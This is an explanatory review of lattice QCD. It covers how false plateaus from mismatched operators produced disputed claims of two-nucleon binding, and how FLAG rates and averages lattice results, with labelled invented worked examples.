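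Energy levels are typically 20 to 50 MeV apart. Bulava and colleagues estimate that the ground state then takes 4 to 10 fm to emerge, unless a group suppresses the other states. The signal degrades badly at about 2 fm, so a group never sees the true plateau in a single correlation function of this type.

The sign of the contamination depends on the operators, because each coefficient in a correlation function is the product of two couplings:

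C(t) = Σ Zₙ(sink) Zₙ(source) e^(−Eₙt)

where the source creates the particles, the sink removes them, and each Z is the strength with which an operator couples to state n. If the source and sink match, every coefficient is a square and therefore positive, and the effective energy can only fall towards the true value. If they differ, some coefficients can be negative, and the effective energy can approach the true value from below.

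The groups that found binding used different operators at the source and the sink. The source was usually a hexaquark operator, which puts all six quarks at the same point and needs little computing time. The sink operator gave each nucleon a definite momentum.

In an invented example, two nucleons do not bind. Their ground state lies exactly at the energy of two separate nucleons, and one excited state lies 30 MeV higher. The excited state has a coefficient of either +0.3 or −0.3 relative to the ground state. The table shows how far the effective energy lies from the true value.

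| Time (fm) | Coefficient +0.3 | Coefficient −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +6.1 MeV | −10.4 MeV |
| 1.5 | +5.8 MeV | −9.4 MeV |
| 2.0 | +5.4 MeV | −8.5 MeV |
| 5.0 | +3.7 MeV | −4.9 MeV |
| 10.0 | +1.8 MeV | −2.1 MeV |
| 20.0 | +0.4 MeV | −0.4 MeV |

With the negative coefficient, a group that looked between 1.5 and 2 fm would see an effective energy about 9 MeV too low and wrongly conclude that the nucleons bind. The effective energy changes by only 0.9 MeV over that range, which the group could not detect through the noise. At the quark masses that Bulava and colleagues used, the noise in a two-nucleon correlation function grows by a factor of about 15 every half femtometre, so an error of 0.5 MeV at 1.5 fm becomes nearly 8 MeV at 2 fm. With the positive coefficient, the group would also get the energy wrong, but it would not conclude that the nucleons bind.

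More states can make the false plateau flatter. Bulava and colleagues showed this with a sum of five exponentials. They set the lowest energy to the value they consider correct and fitted the coefficients to NPLQCD's old deuteron data at four time points. The result is nearly flat between 10 and 20 time steps (about 1.5 to 2.9 fm). It lies some 20 to 24 MeV below the energy they put in, and is still 3 MeV below it at 14.5 fm. They stress that this shows how the mistake could have happened, but does not prove that it did.

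### Why the early checks agreed

NPLQCD did check its results. Wagman, a member of the collaboration, lists several tests that they passed:

- Sources with the quarks smeared over a small region and sources with the quarks at a point gave the same plateau.
- The lowest energy hardly changed with the size of the box, as it should for a bound state, while a higher energy did change, as it should for two unbound nucleons.
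- The scattering behaviour that followed from Lüscher's formula looked reasonable.
- An effective theory of nucleons, adjusted to match the energies of two and three nucleons, reproduced the lattice energy of four.

Nicholson, Berkowitz and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a resolution of the NN controversy*, tested this kind of reasoning on a system with a known answer. They put a simple theory of point-like nucleons in a box, where they could calculate the energies exactly, and chose the strength of the attraction so that the nucleons did not bind. They then imitated the lattice method, using a hexaquark source and sinks of definite momentum.

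The effective energies levelled off below the true ones, and with realistic noise added, this looked like a plateau. Lüscher's formula then gave a bound state that did not exist, and no data point looked out of place. The energy of the false ground state also hardly depended on the size of the box. The proposed explanation is that the energies of weakly interacting nucleons just below the threshold depend little on the volume, and the hexaquark source lowers them by about the same proportion in every box.

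They also tried a stronger attraction that does produce a deeply bound state. With a hexaquark source, every sink then gave the bound state's energy. The old lattice calculations had found well-separated energies for different sinks, so the pattern that seemed to support binding was closer to what unbound nucleons produce.

The match with four nucleons is weak evidence too. The effective theory takes its parameters from the lattice energies, so it can test whether those energies are consistent with each other but not whether they are right. Sinya Aoki makes this point in *Interaction between two hadrons in lattice QCD* (2025). He has a side in the dispute because he works on the HAL QCD method, but the argument does not depend on that method.

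### The later calculations

From about 2018, several groups moved to a matrix method that uses many operators at once. They compute the correlation function between every pair of operators and find the combinations that best separate the energy levels. Most of the operators give each nucleon a definite momentum at both the source and the sink. NPLQCD itself, the Mainz group and a collaboration that included Nicholson all found no evidence of binding with this method.

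NPLQCD did part of this work on the same configurations as its old calculations, so the difference had to come from the operators and the analysis, not from the action, the lattice spacing or the statistics of the gluon fields. This made the comparison more useful than one between different ensembles would have been.

*Constraints on the finite volume two-nucleon spectrum at m_π ≈ 806 MeV* (Detmold, Illa and colleagues, 2024) is NPLQCD's most thorough version of this calculation. It used up to 46 operators for the deuteron and 31 for two neutrons, in a box about 3.4 fm wide. These included a complete set of hexaquark operators, which place six quarks at one point, with the right quantum numbers. The extra operators made little difference to the lowest energies, and sets made only of hexaquark operators gave noticeably worse results.

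Even so, Detmold and colleagues did not conclude that the nucleons are unbound. For exact data, the matrix method guarantees only that at least one true energy lies at or below its lowest estimate, at least two at or below the next, and so on. The estimates are therefore upper bounds, so a bound state that couples very weakly to all the operators could lie below them. In earlier work with this method, NPLQCD found that leaving out the operator matching a level gave a much weaker upper bound.

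Bulava and colleagues first posted their test in May 2025 and revised it in February 2026. They applied the competing methods to a single ensemble, with a pion mass of about 714 MeV, a lattice spacing of 0.086 fm and 1,490 configurations. Their main analysis used between 6 and 21 momentum operators for each combination of symmetry and total momentum.

They calculated the scattering length from 15 energy levels for the deuteron and 8 for two neutrons. In their convention, it is positive for a bound state and negative for an attraction too weak to bind. In units of the inverse pion mass, it was −5.06 ± 0.63 for the deuteron and −3.06 ± 0.91 for two neutrons. They rule out a bound deuteron on this ensemble by more than five standard errors. The exclusion is weaker for two neutrons, at about 2.5 to 3 standard errors by their estimate.

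They then added a hexaquark operator to the matrix, using 400 of the configurations. This produced one new energy level far above the others and left the low levels unchanged. They also ran the HAL QCD method on all 1,490 configurations, with 16 sources on each. It also found no bound state, but its scattering results differ slightly from those of the matrix method for reasons the group has not settled.

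NPLQCD had pointed out that a mixed correlation function could in principle do better than the matrix method. In its example, two operators couple weakly to the same bound state, but strongly to different excited states. The excited contributions then cancel out of the mixed correlation function, leaving only the bound state.

Bulava and colleagues consider this contrived because it requires some couplings to be exactly zero. In their modified version, the two operators couple to the bound state with strengths of 0.04 and 0.08, so its contribution to the mixed function is 0.0032. If each operator also couples to the other's excited state with a strength of 0.03, each excited state contributes about 0.03, nine times as much as the bound state. The mixed function then takes about as long to reach the right energy as the matrix method does.

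This makes a hidden bound state unlikely, though not impossible. It would have to couple so weakly to the momentum operators and to every local hexaquark operator that the matrix method misses it, yet still dominate the one correlation function that combines both types of operator.

The test used a single lattice spacing, which is a larger gap. Simulations of the H dibaryon, a possible particle made of six quarks, have shown large errors from the lattice spacing. Bulava and colleagues do not expect the same for two nucleons, citing preliminary results in which the nucleons move further from binding as the spacing shrinks.

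Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used lighter quarks in *Two-nucleon systems at m_π ≈ 292 MeV from lattice QCD*. Their three boxes were about 2.5, 3.4 and 5.1 fm wide, with 731 to 981 configurations each, all at a lattice spacing of 0.105 fm. They used the same momentum operators at the source and sink, and no hexaquark operators.

They found a virtual state in both channels, meaning that the nucleons attract each other but not strongly enough to bind. It lies 6 MeV below threshold in the deuteron channel and 11 MeV below in the two-neutron channel, with errors of about 3 to 6 MeV. A second analysis, which included single-pion exchange, also gave a virtual state in both channels, about 2 MeV below threshold.

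The deuteron result was the same in every bootstrap sample. For two neutrons, about 80% of samples gave a virtual state and most of the rest gave a bound one, so the data do not firmly exclude a bound state. Zhang and colleagues also ignored the mixing between two ways the nucleons can orbit each other, and they say this mixing could be essential for a bound deuteron.

*Quark-Mass Dependence of Light-Nuclei Masses from Lattice QCD* (2026) directly compared matched and mismatched operators for several light nuclei. At a pion mass of about 700 MeV, matched operators gave smaller energy shifts for every nucleus. The lowest two-nucleon energies lay within about 10 MeV of the threshold. Two nucleons can have an energy slightly below the threshold without being bound, because any attraction lowers their energy in a finite box.

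### Whether the field now agrees

In his February 2025 review, Aoki describes a consensus in the lattice community that the old results with hexaquark sources are unreliable because of false plateaus, and he concludes that two nucleons are unbound at heavier pion masses. As evidence he quotes André Walker-Loud, who said at the 2023 lattice conference, "I believe the old results are wrong (including those I was involved with)".

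NPLQCD's papers support only part of this. In a 2024 talk, written up in March 2025, Wagman accepts that reading an energy from a mismatched correlation function requires an additional physical argument. He also says the matrix results are not evidence for bound states. But he does not see how the matrix method could rigorously exclude the old results, since no set of operators can cover every possible state. Detmold and colleagues had said much the same a year earlier.

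In these papers, then, NPLQCD now treats binding as an open question rather than as established. Both papers came out before the test by Bulava and colleagues, who dispute the premise that the matrix method only sets upper bounds. They argue that contamination from states outside the operator set dies away with time at a known kind of rate. This is true at long enough times for any state with a nonzero coupling, but a very weakly coupled state might not appear within the time range of the data.

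A method that bounds the energy from both below and above would settle the matter more clearly. Wagman and his colleagues have developed one based on the Lanczos algorithm, a standard technique for finding the eigenvalues of large matrices. Its two-sided error bounds remain valid even when excited states contribute strongly.

Bulava and colleagues also point out that NPLQCD and others used the same mismatched correlation functions to calculate how nuclei respond to outside forces, and assumed deep binding when they interpreted the results. They argue that if the binding is not real, those results have an error that nobody has estimated. Aoki extends the objection to the reported bound states of three or more nucleons.

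The groups that reported binding shared an error, although their results looked independent by the usual measures. They had used several pion masses, more than one action and their own ensembles. When Walker-Loud sorted all the results by their operators, the deeply bound pairs came from calculations with hexaquark sources, and the calculations with more spread-out sources found none. Each new calculation with a hexaquark source repeated the same error. The checks on volume and scattering repeated it too, because they started from the same false energies. The agreement between these results therefore showed only that the method was reproducible.

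The newer results need the same scrutiny. The Mainz group, NPLQCD, Bulava et al., and Zhang et al. all rely on a matrix of mostly momentum operators, and Zhang et al. left out hexaquarks because the others had found them unnecessary. HAL QCD's agreement is stronger evidence than agreement from another matrix calculation would be, because its method does not need to isolate a single energy level and so has different weaknesses.

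The strongest test will come at the real quark masses, where the answer is known from experiment. A sound method should find the deuteron bound by about 2.2 MeV and two neutrons unbound.

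## Rating a calculation by FLAG's criteria

For many quantities in quark physics, the Flavour Lattice Averaging Group (FLAG) decides which calculations are good enough to include when averaging the results of independent groups. Aarts and colleagues call it a central example of how the lattice community validates its results. FLAG began in November 2007, and its members are specialists in lattice QCD, chiral perturbation theory and testing the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, against experiment. They want other physicists to be able to look up the best current lattice value of a quantity without studying the original papers.

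FLAG publishes a new report about every three years, with smaller updates on its website in between. The first, in 2010, covered only quantities involving light quarks. A second averaging group joined for the 2013 edition, when FLAG had 28 members, according to *Lattice inputs to Flavor Physics* (2015), an account by members of FLAG. Further editions came out in 2016, 2019 and 2021. The sixth, *FLAG Review 2024* by Aoki and colleagues, covers papers that appeared by 30 April 2024. It came out in *Physical Review D* in 2026 and has 437 pages and 189 tables.

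### Members and rules

FLAG has an Editorial Board of three, which coordinates the work and organises votes on procedure. An Advisory Board of five oversees the content and membership, helps settle disputes and approves the final text. Eight working groups write reviews of particular quantities, such as the quark masses or the strong coupling, and circulate their drafts to all members for criticism.

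Nearly everyone who can judge a lattice calculation has also worked on one, so FLAG's members often have a stake in the results they review. Thomas Blum of RBC/UKQCD, for example, coordinates the working group on quark masses, and one of the calculations in that group's average comes from RBC/UKQCD. Aoki and colleagues list several rules that limit the conflict of interest:

- The members of a working group must all belong to different collaborations.
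- Authors in general do not review or rate their own papers.
- FLAG consults each collaboration about the ratings of its calculations.
- The Advisory Board has members from America, Asia/Oceania and Europe, and any replacement in FLAG must keep or improve the balance between regions and collaborations.

The words "in general" allow exceptions, and a collaboration that FLAG consults can argue for a better rating as well as correct a mistake. But the ratings depend mostly on numbers that anyone can find in the original paper, such as the lattice spacings, which limits the room for favouritism. FLAG wants everyone to accept its tables as a description of the work, and takes sole responsibility for the conclusions it draws from them.

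Once a full draft exists, FLAG also asks outsiders to comment. Each section gets one lattice expert, who may be a former member, and one theorist who works on particle decays but not on the lattice. The section on setting the scale has only a lattice expert. These reviewers are not anonymous, and they discuss their comments with the working group. They advise FLAG but do not decide what it publishes.

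A paper must also have passed peer review at a journal to enter an average. FLAG makes an exception for simple updates of published results. In the 2024 edition, it included two papers that were preprints at the closing date and later appeared in journals.

### The thresholds

FLAG rates each source of systematic error separately, with one of three symbols. A green star means the simulation's parameters allow satisfactory control of the error. A green circle means they allow a reasonable attempt at estimating it, though a better one is possible. A red square means reasonable control is unlikely, and a single red square excludes the result from the average.

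| Criterion | Green star | Green circle |
|---|---|---|
| Chiral extrapolation | Lightest pion below 200 MeV, with at least three pion masses; or two pion masses, one within 10 MeV of 135 MeV and the other below 200 MeV | Lightest pion from 200 to 400 MeV, with at least three pion masses; or two pion masses, with the lightest below 200 MeV; or a single pion mass within 10 MeV of 135 MeV |
| Continuum extrapolation | At least three lattice spacings, with at least two below 0.1 fm and (a_max/a_min)² ≥ 2 | At least two lattice spacings, with at least one below 0.1 fm and (a_max/a_min)² ≥ 1.4 |
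| Finite volume | (Mπ/200 MeV)² exp(4 − MπL) < 1, or at least three volumes | (Mπ/200 MeV)² exp(3 − MπL) < 1, or at least two volumes |
| Renormalisation | Non-perturbative, meaning that the group computes the factor by simulation | Calculated by hand to first order or higher, with a reasonable estimate of the terms left out |

Anything that misses the conditions for a circle gets a red square.

In the continuum criterion, a squared ratio of 2 between the coarsest and finest lattice spacings means that an a² error halves from one to the other. FLAG assumes that the action has no error linear in a, and requires an additional spacing for actions that have one.

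In the finite-volume criterion, Mπ is the lightest pion mass that the group simulated and L is the width of the largest box at that mass. At 135 MeV, a star requires L above about 4.7 fm and a circle requires L above about 3.2 fm. At 200 MeV, a star requires L above about 3.9 fm. Every box must also be wider than 2 fm.

Calculations that include electromagnetism have a second volume rating, and FLAG uses the worse of the two. A star requires 1/(MπL)ⁿ below 0.02 or at least four volumes, and a circle requires it below 0.04 or at least three volumes. Here n is the lowest power of 1/L that the group can't subtract exactly. In the common QED_L set-up with the first two terms subtracted, n is 3, and MπL above 3.7 earns a star. Without the subtraction, n is 1 and MπL would have to exceed 50, which means a box 73 fm wide at the real pion mass. The group then has to simulate several volumes instead.

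Staggered quarks have sixteen pions, and FLAG uses the root mean square of their masses, which it calls conservative. That is true for the chiral criterion, because the average is heavier than the lightest pion. But it makes the volume criterion easier to meet, because finite-volume effects are smaller for heavier pions. If a group uses different actions for valence and sea quarks, FLAG applies the volume criterion to the lighter of the pions that contain a valence quark.

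FLAG adds to or changes its criteria for some quantities. For the up and down quark masses, it also rates how the group treated electromagnetism and the difference between the two masses. For nucleons, it lowers the upper limit for a circle in the chiral criterion from 400 to 300 MeV and rates how well the group controlled excited states, which caused the false plateaus in the two-nucleon dispute. Heavy-quark actions must reach a minimum level of improvement.

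### Rating the invented example

Suppose the group in the invented example, with its three lattice spacings, used pion masses of 135, 220 and 310 MeV and a box of 5.5 fm at 135 MeV. Then MπL is 135 × 5.5 / 197.3 = 3.76, and the volume expression is (135/200)² × exp(4 − 3.76) = 0.58.

| Criterion | Invented calculation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chiral extrapolation | Three pion masses, the lightest 135 MeV | star |
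| Continuum extrapolation | 0.12, 0.09 and 0.06 fm; two below 0.1 fm; squared ratio 4 | star |
| Finite volume | Expression equals 0.58 | star |

With less data, the group would keep some of these stars. A 4.5 fm box would raise the volume expression to 1.1 and lower the finite-volume rating to a circle. Without the 0.06 fm ensemble, the continuum rating would also be a circle, because the squared ratio of the remaining spacings, 0.12 and 0.09 fm, is 1.8. The result could still enter an average in either case. With only the 0.12 fm ensemble, the continuum rating would be a red square and FLAG would exclude the result from its averages.

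The three stars depend on what the group simulated, not on how it fitted the data. A paper that reported the straight-line fit to three points, which was 1.5 errors too low, would get the same stars as one that reported the quadratic fit.

### What the stars leave out

In the first two editions of the FLAG review, the symbols rated how reliable a paper's estimates of its systematic errors were. Since 2016, FLAG has intended them to rate the simulation's parameters, and the working groups discuss the analysis in the text. A result with no red squares can therefore still be left out of the average, though Aoki and colleagues say this is rare. It usually happens when a paper gives only a statistical error, or when its error budget obviously omits something important.

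FLAG also checks the criteria one at a time, so a calculation can have enough spacings and enough pion masses without having them in useful combinations. RBC/UKQCD's 2014 calculation of the quark masses has stars in every category. It used boxes of about 5.4 fm with nearly physical pions at spacings of 0.114 and 0.084 fm. Its third spacing, 0.063 fm, came from a simulation with 371 MeV pions in a box of only about 2 fm. Only two of the spacings were therefore near the physical point, and the group had to assume that the effects of the spacing are similar at both pion masses. That may well be a good assumption, but the calculation would have earned its stars even if it weren't.

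FLAG's general criteria do not cover the number of configurations or autocorrelation. Autocorrelation gets worse at the fine lattice spacings that the continuum criterion encourages. Aoki and colleagues write that physicists usually assume groups have controlled the resulting errors. FLAG also has no rating for blinding.

Old calculations of the strange quark mass give some idea of whether the ratings identify bad results. The 2024 average for simulations with N_f = 2+1 is 92.4 ± 1.0 MeV. In 2008 the Japanese PACS-CS collaboration, which had a pion light enough for a star, obtained 72.72 ± 0.78 MeV, 25 times its quoted error below the average. That calculation has red squares for the continuum, the volume and the renormalisation. Four years later the collaboration obtained 83.6 ± 2.3 MeV, almost four times the quoted error below the average, with red squares for the continuum and the volume.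 In both cases the quoted error was far too small, and a reader could have seen from the ratings that there was reason for caution.

The collaboration's 2009 result also has red squares for the continuum and the volume, but its value of 92.75 ± 1.11 MeV agrees almost perfectly with the average. A calculation with poor parameters can still give the right value, and nobody could have known in advance which of the three would. FLAG excludes all three and includes a 2023 result of 98.8 ± 5.5 MeV, which has a much larger error but uses better parameters.

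Working groups also use judgement when they apply the thresholds. The QCDSF and UKQCD collaborations simulated QCD and electromagnetism together in boxes of 1.6, 2.2 and 3.3 fm, and reported that the volume made no visible difference to the quark masses. Three volumes can be enough for a circle, although one of these was below the 2 fm minimum. The working group gave a red square because theory predicts effects of around 10% on meson masses in such boxes, which is inconsistent with the collaborations' claim. (The result would have failed anyway, because it used only one lattice spacing.)

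FLAG sometimes uses its judgement in a calculation's favour. ETMC's 2021 calculation of the quark masses used lattice spacings of 0.095, 0.082 and 0.069 fm. Aoki and colleagues say that it passes the strictest criteria in every category, although the squared ratio of the largest spacing to the smallest is 1.9 and a star requires at least 2. The result would also have entered the average with a circle, but a reader who wants to apply the thresholds strictly should redo the arithmetic.

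### How far the extrapolation goes

For the 2024 edition, FLAG added a test that uses the results as well as the parameters. It compares the value at the finest lattice spacing with the extrapolated value:

δ = |Q(a_min) − Q(0)| / σ

where σ is the error on Q(0). If δ is large, the group's answer lies many errors away from anything it simulated, and it depends heavily on the fit form. A working group may then multiply the error by

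s = max[1, 1 + 2(δ − 3)/3]

before it computes the average. The factor is 1 for δ up to 3, and then grows by two thirds for each further unit of δ. The published tables keep the original error.

The invented group's value at 0.06 fm was 1.2116, and the test treats its fits very differently.

| Result | Q at a = 0 | δ | Factor | Error after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, all three points | 1.1962 ± 0.0025 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 0.0077 |
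| Straight line, two finest points | 1.1983 ± 0.0039 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.0049 |
| Quadratic, all three points | 1.2001 ± 0.0061 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.0061 |
| Average of the three fits | 1.1977 ± 0.0043 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.0050 |

The test triples the error of the three-point linear fit, so the true value is only half of the enlarged error away from the fit's result. The test does not change the quadratic fit's error, which is already large enough.

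The test would help even more if the calculation only just qualified for a continuum star. Spacings of 0.12, 0.095 and 0.084 fm include two below 0.1 fm, and the squared ratio of the largest to the smallest is 2.04. With the same formula and the same errors of 0.002, a straight-line fit gives 1.1934 ± 0.0040, which is too low by 1.7 times its error. The fit's chi-squared is below 0.1, but δ is 7.8, which would raise the error to about 0.017.

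Once δ is above 3, the inflated error equals two thirds of the distance between the finest point and the extrapolated value, minus the original error, so reducing the original error makes the inflated error larger. If the invented group ran eight times as many configurations and used the quadratic, which is the correct fit, its error would fall from 0.0061 to 0.0021. But δ would rise to 5.4 and the inflated error would be 0.0055, hardly better than before. Adding still more configurations would increase the inflated error. To benefit, the group would need a finer spacing, which reduces the distance. That incentive is sensible when nobody is sure of the fit form, but the formula gives a group that has the right form too large an error.

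This may be one reason to leave the decision to people. FLAG asks its working groups to work out and report δ for every calculation in an average. It does not exclude any result because of δ, and each group decides whether to inflate the error. The quark-mass group found large values of δ for two calculations and inflated neither error.

In ETMC's 2021 calculation, δ was between 4 and 4.5 in individual fits, which would give factors of 1.7 to 2. The working group pointed out that the collaboration had also estimated a systematic error about as large as the statistical one. Including both is reasonable, because δ should use the full error, and would reduce a δ of 4.5 to about 3.2 and the factor to about 1.1.

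The other case is harder to judge. A 2018 calculation by the Fermilab, MILC and TUMQCD collaborations included some extrapolations with δ of about 14, for which the formula gives a factor of more than 8. These were for heavy quarks, but the strange quark mass came from the same global fit. The extrapolations below 3 GeV were much better and used up to five lattice spacings, and the working group believed that the heavy-quark data had little influence on the light masses. It also wrote that how the heavy quarks affect the precision of the light masses deserves further investigation, so its decision rested partly on an assumption it had not been able to check.

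ETMC's calculation also gives some evidence that large extrapolations are a warning sign. The collaboration determined the masses from mesons and from baryons, and the meson determination had a much larger continuum extrapolation. The baryon result agreed well with FLAG's average, while the meson result was high. FLAG notes that the determinations with large extrapolations are in greater tension with the rest. All of them had passed the ordinary continuum criterion.

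### How the criteria have changed

The idea behind this test is more than ten years old. *Review of lattice results concerning low energy particle physics* (2013), FLAG's second edition, records that the heavy-quark working groups preferred to rate the continuum limit by criteria based on the data, while the light-quark groups used fixed values of the lattice spacing. *Review of lattice results concerning low-energy particle physics* (2016), the next edition, describes this difference as largely a matter of choice. FLAG then settled on common thresholds that included a minimum range of spacings, and let individual working groups use the data-driven criteria if they wished.

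FLAG has made the chiral criterion stricter over the years but has relaxed the one for renormalisation. In its 2010 edition, it gave a red square to every result that used first-order perturbation theory. In 2013 FLAG decided that this was too restrictive, because groups often estimated the error from the missing terms conservatively and reliably, and it has allowed such results a circle since.

*FLAG Review 2019* (2019), *FLAG Review 2021* (2021) and the 2024 edition all state that the standards tighten as lattice calculations become more accurate. But the chiral, continuum and volume thresholds in the table have not changed since 2019, and the best calculations now far exceed them. BMW used seven lattice spacings from 0.132 to 0.048 fm, and the squared ratio of the largest to the smallest is 7.6. A group with three spacings and a squared ratio of 2 gets the same star.

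Aoki and colleagues call their own FLAG criteria "subjective and evolving" and concede that ratings can oversimplify. They also warn groups against trying to earn stars, since reducing the largest error may do more good than improving the rating of a small one. They argue that ratings are still needed because people would otherwise use lattice results without any critical assessment, which FLAG called a "common practice" in 2013.

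The most specific published doubts concern the strong coupling, α_s, which has its own criteria. To determine it, a group computes a short-distance quantity on the lattice and compares it with a series in powers of α_s. The series is reliable only at a high energy scale μ, where the coupling is small. But the lattice cannot resolve distances shorter than its spacing a, so μa must also be small, and few simulations satisfy both conditions. *Lattice determinations of the strong coupling* (2021), a review by Luigi Del Debbio and Alberto Ramos, describes calculations that FLAG leaves out because they cannot reach a high enough scale while keeping the continuum extrapolation under control.

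*FLAG's 2024 report and future directions* (Del Debbio, Petreczky and Sint, 2025) sets out the limits. A star requires an effective coupling below 0.2 at every data point. A circle requires a coupling below 0.4 everywhere and below 0.25 at one point or more. The continuum criterion gives a circle for three spacings with μa below 1.5 that reach down to 1, if the action is fully improved. This limit is generous, because by the rough estimate (μa)² for the error, the expansion in the spacing has barely begun to work at μa = 1.

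These criteria have also stayed the same since 2019. In *The strong coupling constant* (2022), a review by many physicists, FLAG's contributors wrote that there were indications the criteria might need revision. At a workshop in December 2025, Del Debbio and colleagues, who form FLAG's working group on the strong coupling, said that the structure of the criteria still seemed adequate but that the numerical limits "should be tightened eventually". Tighter limits would probably exclude several calculations, because most groups still do not use step scaling, a method that reaches high energies through a series of progressively smaller boxes, and so have to work at lower scales.

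FLAG's 2024 edition includes an analysis proposed by Del Debbio and Ramos, which estimates the error from the missing terms in the series by changing the energy scale at which a group makes the comparison and seeing how far the result moves. The shifts were in line with the errors FLAG had already assigned. Del Debbio and colleagues suggest that the analysis could become an additional criterion. They also favour case-by-case assessments that compare a result's error with the distance of its extrapolation, as δ does. FLAG (2026) listed its future directions as a topic for its collaboration meeting in Edinburgh on 11 May 2026.

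## Averaging the rated results

FLAG combines the calculations that have no red square into one number for each quantity. An ordinary weighted average works only if the results are independent and agree with each other, but many of them share ensembles, and some disagree by more than their errors can explain.

### What goes into an average

FLAG publishes averages and estimates. Aoki and colleagues calculate an average with a fixed formula when there are several good calculations and all their errors, including those the ratings do not cover, appear to be under control. If only one calculation passes and all its errors appear to be under control, its result also counts as an average.

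FLAG makes an estimate by judgement, with no set method, when it thinks the averaging formula would give too small an error, since a group can underestimate a systematic error even in a calculation with good ratings.

FLAG also tends to be more cautious than the formula implies when one result dominates an average. Such an average deserves less confidence than one based on several different calculations that agree, but FLAG says that nobody can quantify the difference and that the quoted error does not reflect it.

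FLAG averages only peer-reviewed results. When a group updates a published result, the update replaces the older one, because the two usually share some configurations and averaging them would count the shared data twice.

FLAG averages simulations with different numbers of sea-quark flavours separately, because it knows of no way to predict how much their results should differ. Leaving charm quarks out of the sea mainly shifts the lattice spacing, and groups absorb this shift when they set the scale from experiment. FLAG expects the remaining effect to be small for most quantities and says that combining N_f = 2+1 and N_f = 2+1+1 results might be reasonable, but it keeps them separate.

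Separate averages can also hide disagreements. Tsang (2025) noted in *Status and outlook of quark flavour physics* that splitting the calculations of a B meson's decay into a D* meson by flavour number makes it less likely that the results in either average will conflict.

### The formula

Suppose there are M results, and result i has the value xᵢ and several separate errors: one statistical, the rest systematic. FLAG adds these in quadrature to get a total error σᵢ, and weights each result by the inverse square of its total error:

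ωᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

x_av = Σᵢ ωᵢxᵢ

If the results were independent, the error on the average would be 1/√(Σ 1/σᵢ²). To allow for shared errors, FLAG uses a prescription by the physicist Michael Schmelling. Let σᵢ;ⱼ be the part of result i's error that comes from sources it shares with result j, again added in quadrature. Then

Cᵢᵢ = σᵢ², Cᵢⱼ = σᵢ;ⱼ × σⱼ;ᵢ for i ≠ j

σ_av² = Σᵢ Σⱼ ωᵢωⱼCᵢⱼ

The second expression for C assumes that the shared parts are 100% correlated. FLAG assumes this whenever it has reason to think that two results share a source of error, even if the overlap is partial.

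The last step checks whether the results agree:

χ² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x_av)²/σᵢ²

An average of M results has M − 1 degrees of freedom. If χ² per degree of freedom is greater than 1, FLAG multiplies the errors by the stretch factor S = √(χ²/dof). Otherwise it leaves the errors unchanged.

A shared source of error can be harder to trace when a calculation takes an input from a published average. FLAG's average for the mixing of B mesons with their antiparticles includes a calculation that divides its result by a published world average of f_B². The other calculations used their own values of f_B², whose errors are correlated with the error on the world average. FLAG extended Schmelling's prescription to include this indirect correlation, and says this is the only such case it has met.

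### Averaging the invented example

Suppose two other invented groups, B and C, have also computed Q, whose true value is 1.200. Result A is the first group's model average, with the statistical and systematic errors from its error budget. Group B used the same ensembles as group A, while group C generated its own. Because A involves a large extrapolation, FLAG could inflate its error by a factor of 1.2, but here the working group leaves the error unchanged.

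| Result | Value | Statistical error | Systematic error | Total error | Weight | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1977 | 0.0040 | 0.0016 | 0.0043 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| B | 1.2060 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | 0.0036 | 0.41 | 3.03 |
| C | 1.1930 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0042 | 0.30 | 2.51 |

The weighted average is 1.1997. Its error would be 0.0023 if the results were independent, but A and B share their statistical fluctuations. The covariance between them is 0.0040 × 0.0030 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which raises the error to 0.0029. With two degrees of freedom, the total χ² is 5.76, or 2.88 per degree of freedom, so the stretch factor is 1.70 and the final result is 1.1997 ± 0.0049.

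This error is larger than that of any single input. B alone would have given an error of 0.0036, but its value is 1.7 errors too high. C is off by about as much in the other direction, so the average is very close to the true value, though nobody could know that from the three results.

The correlation changes the error on the average but not the weights, so A and B together get 70% of the weight although they use the same configurations. Using the full covariance to set the weights would cut A's share to 8%. But if A's statistical error were 0.0045 instead of 0.0040, A's weight would be negative, so a higher value of A would lower the average. That is probably a good reason to use the assumed correlations only for the error.

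The χ² test also treats all three results as independent. A and B differ by 0.0083, about 1.5 times the error on their difference if they are independent. If their statistical errors are fully correlated, that error falls to 0.0027, and the difference is 3.0 times the error. Including the correlation in χ² would raise the stretch factor from 1.70 to 2.6. Assuming 100% correlation gives a cautious error on the average, but the published χ² can still understate how badly two related results disagree.

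### A real average

FLAG's average of f_K/f_π, the ratio of the kaon's decay constant to the pion's, is one of its most precise. Five calculations with N_f = 2+1+1 qualify for the average. The weights below follow from the published errors.

| Calculation | f_K/f_π (statistical)(systematic) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fermilab/MILC, 2017 | 1.1944(15)(12) | 46% |
| HPQCD, 2013 | 1.1916(15)(16) | 36% |
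| CalLat, 2020 | 1.1942(32)(31) | 9% |
| ETMC, 2021 | 1.1957(44)(7) | 9% |
| ETMC, 2014 | 1.184(12)(11) | under 1% |

The Fermilab and MILC collaborations published 1.1950 with systematic errors of +0.0006 and −0.0018. FLAG makes such errors symmetric and shifts the central value by half the difference between them, which gives the 1.1944 in the table.

Fermilab/MILC, HPQCD and CalLat share some ensembles that MILC generated, so FLAG treats their statistical errors as 100% correlated. Fermilab/MILC and HPQCD also use the same valence-quark action, and FLAG treats their systematic errors as 100% correlated too.

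The average is 1.1934 with an error of 0.0019, which matches the published 1.1934(19). Ignoring correlations would reduce the error to 0.0013. The χ² per degree of freedom is about 0.4, so FLAG does not enlarge the error.

The Fermilab/MILC result alone has an error of 0.0019, and the other four calculations do not make the average noticeably more precise. The two results with the most weight count almost as one. The 2021 ETMC calculation is more useful as a check than its 9% weight suggests, because it uses a different action and its own ensembles.

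The average for the kaon form factor, f₊(0) = 0.9698(17), relies even more on one group. It combines 0.9696(15)(11) from Fermilab/MILC, which gets 86% of the weight, with 0.9709(45)(9) from ETMC. Aoki and colleagues write that an independent calculation of similar precision "would be highly welcome", since using f₊(0) puts the first row of the CKM matrix three standard deviations from unitarity. Using f_K/f_π instead reduces the gap to 1.7 standard deviations.

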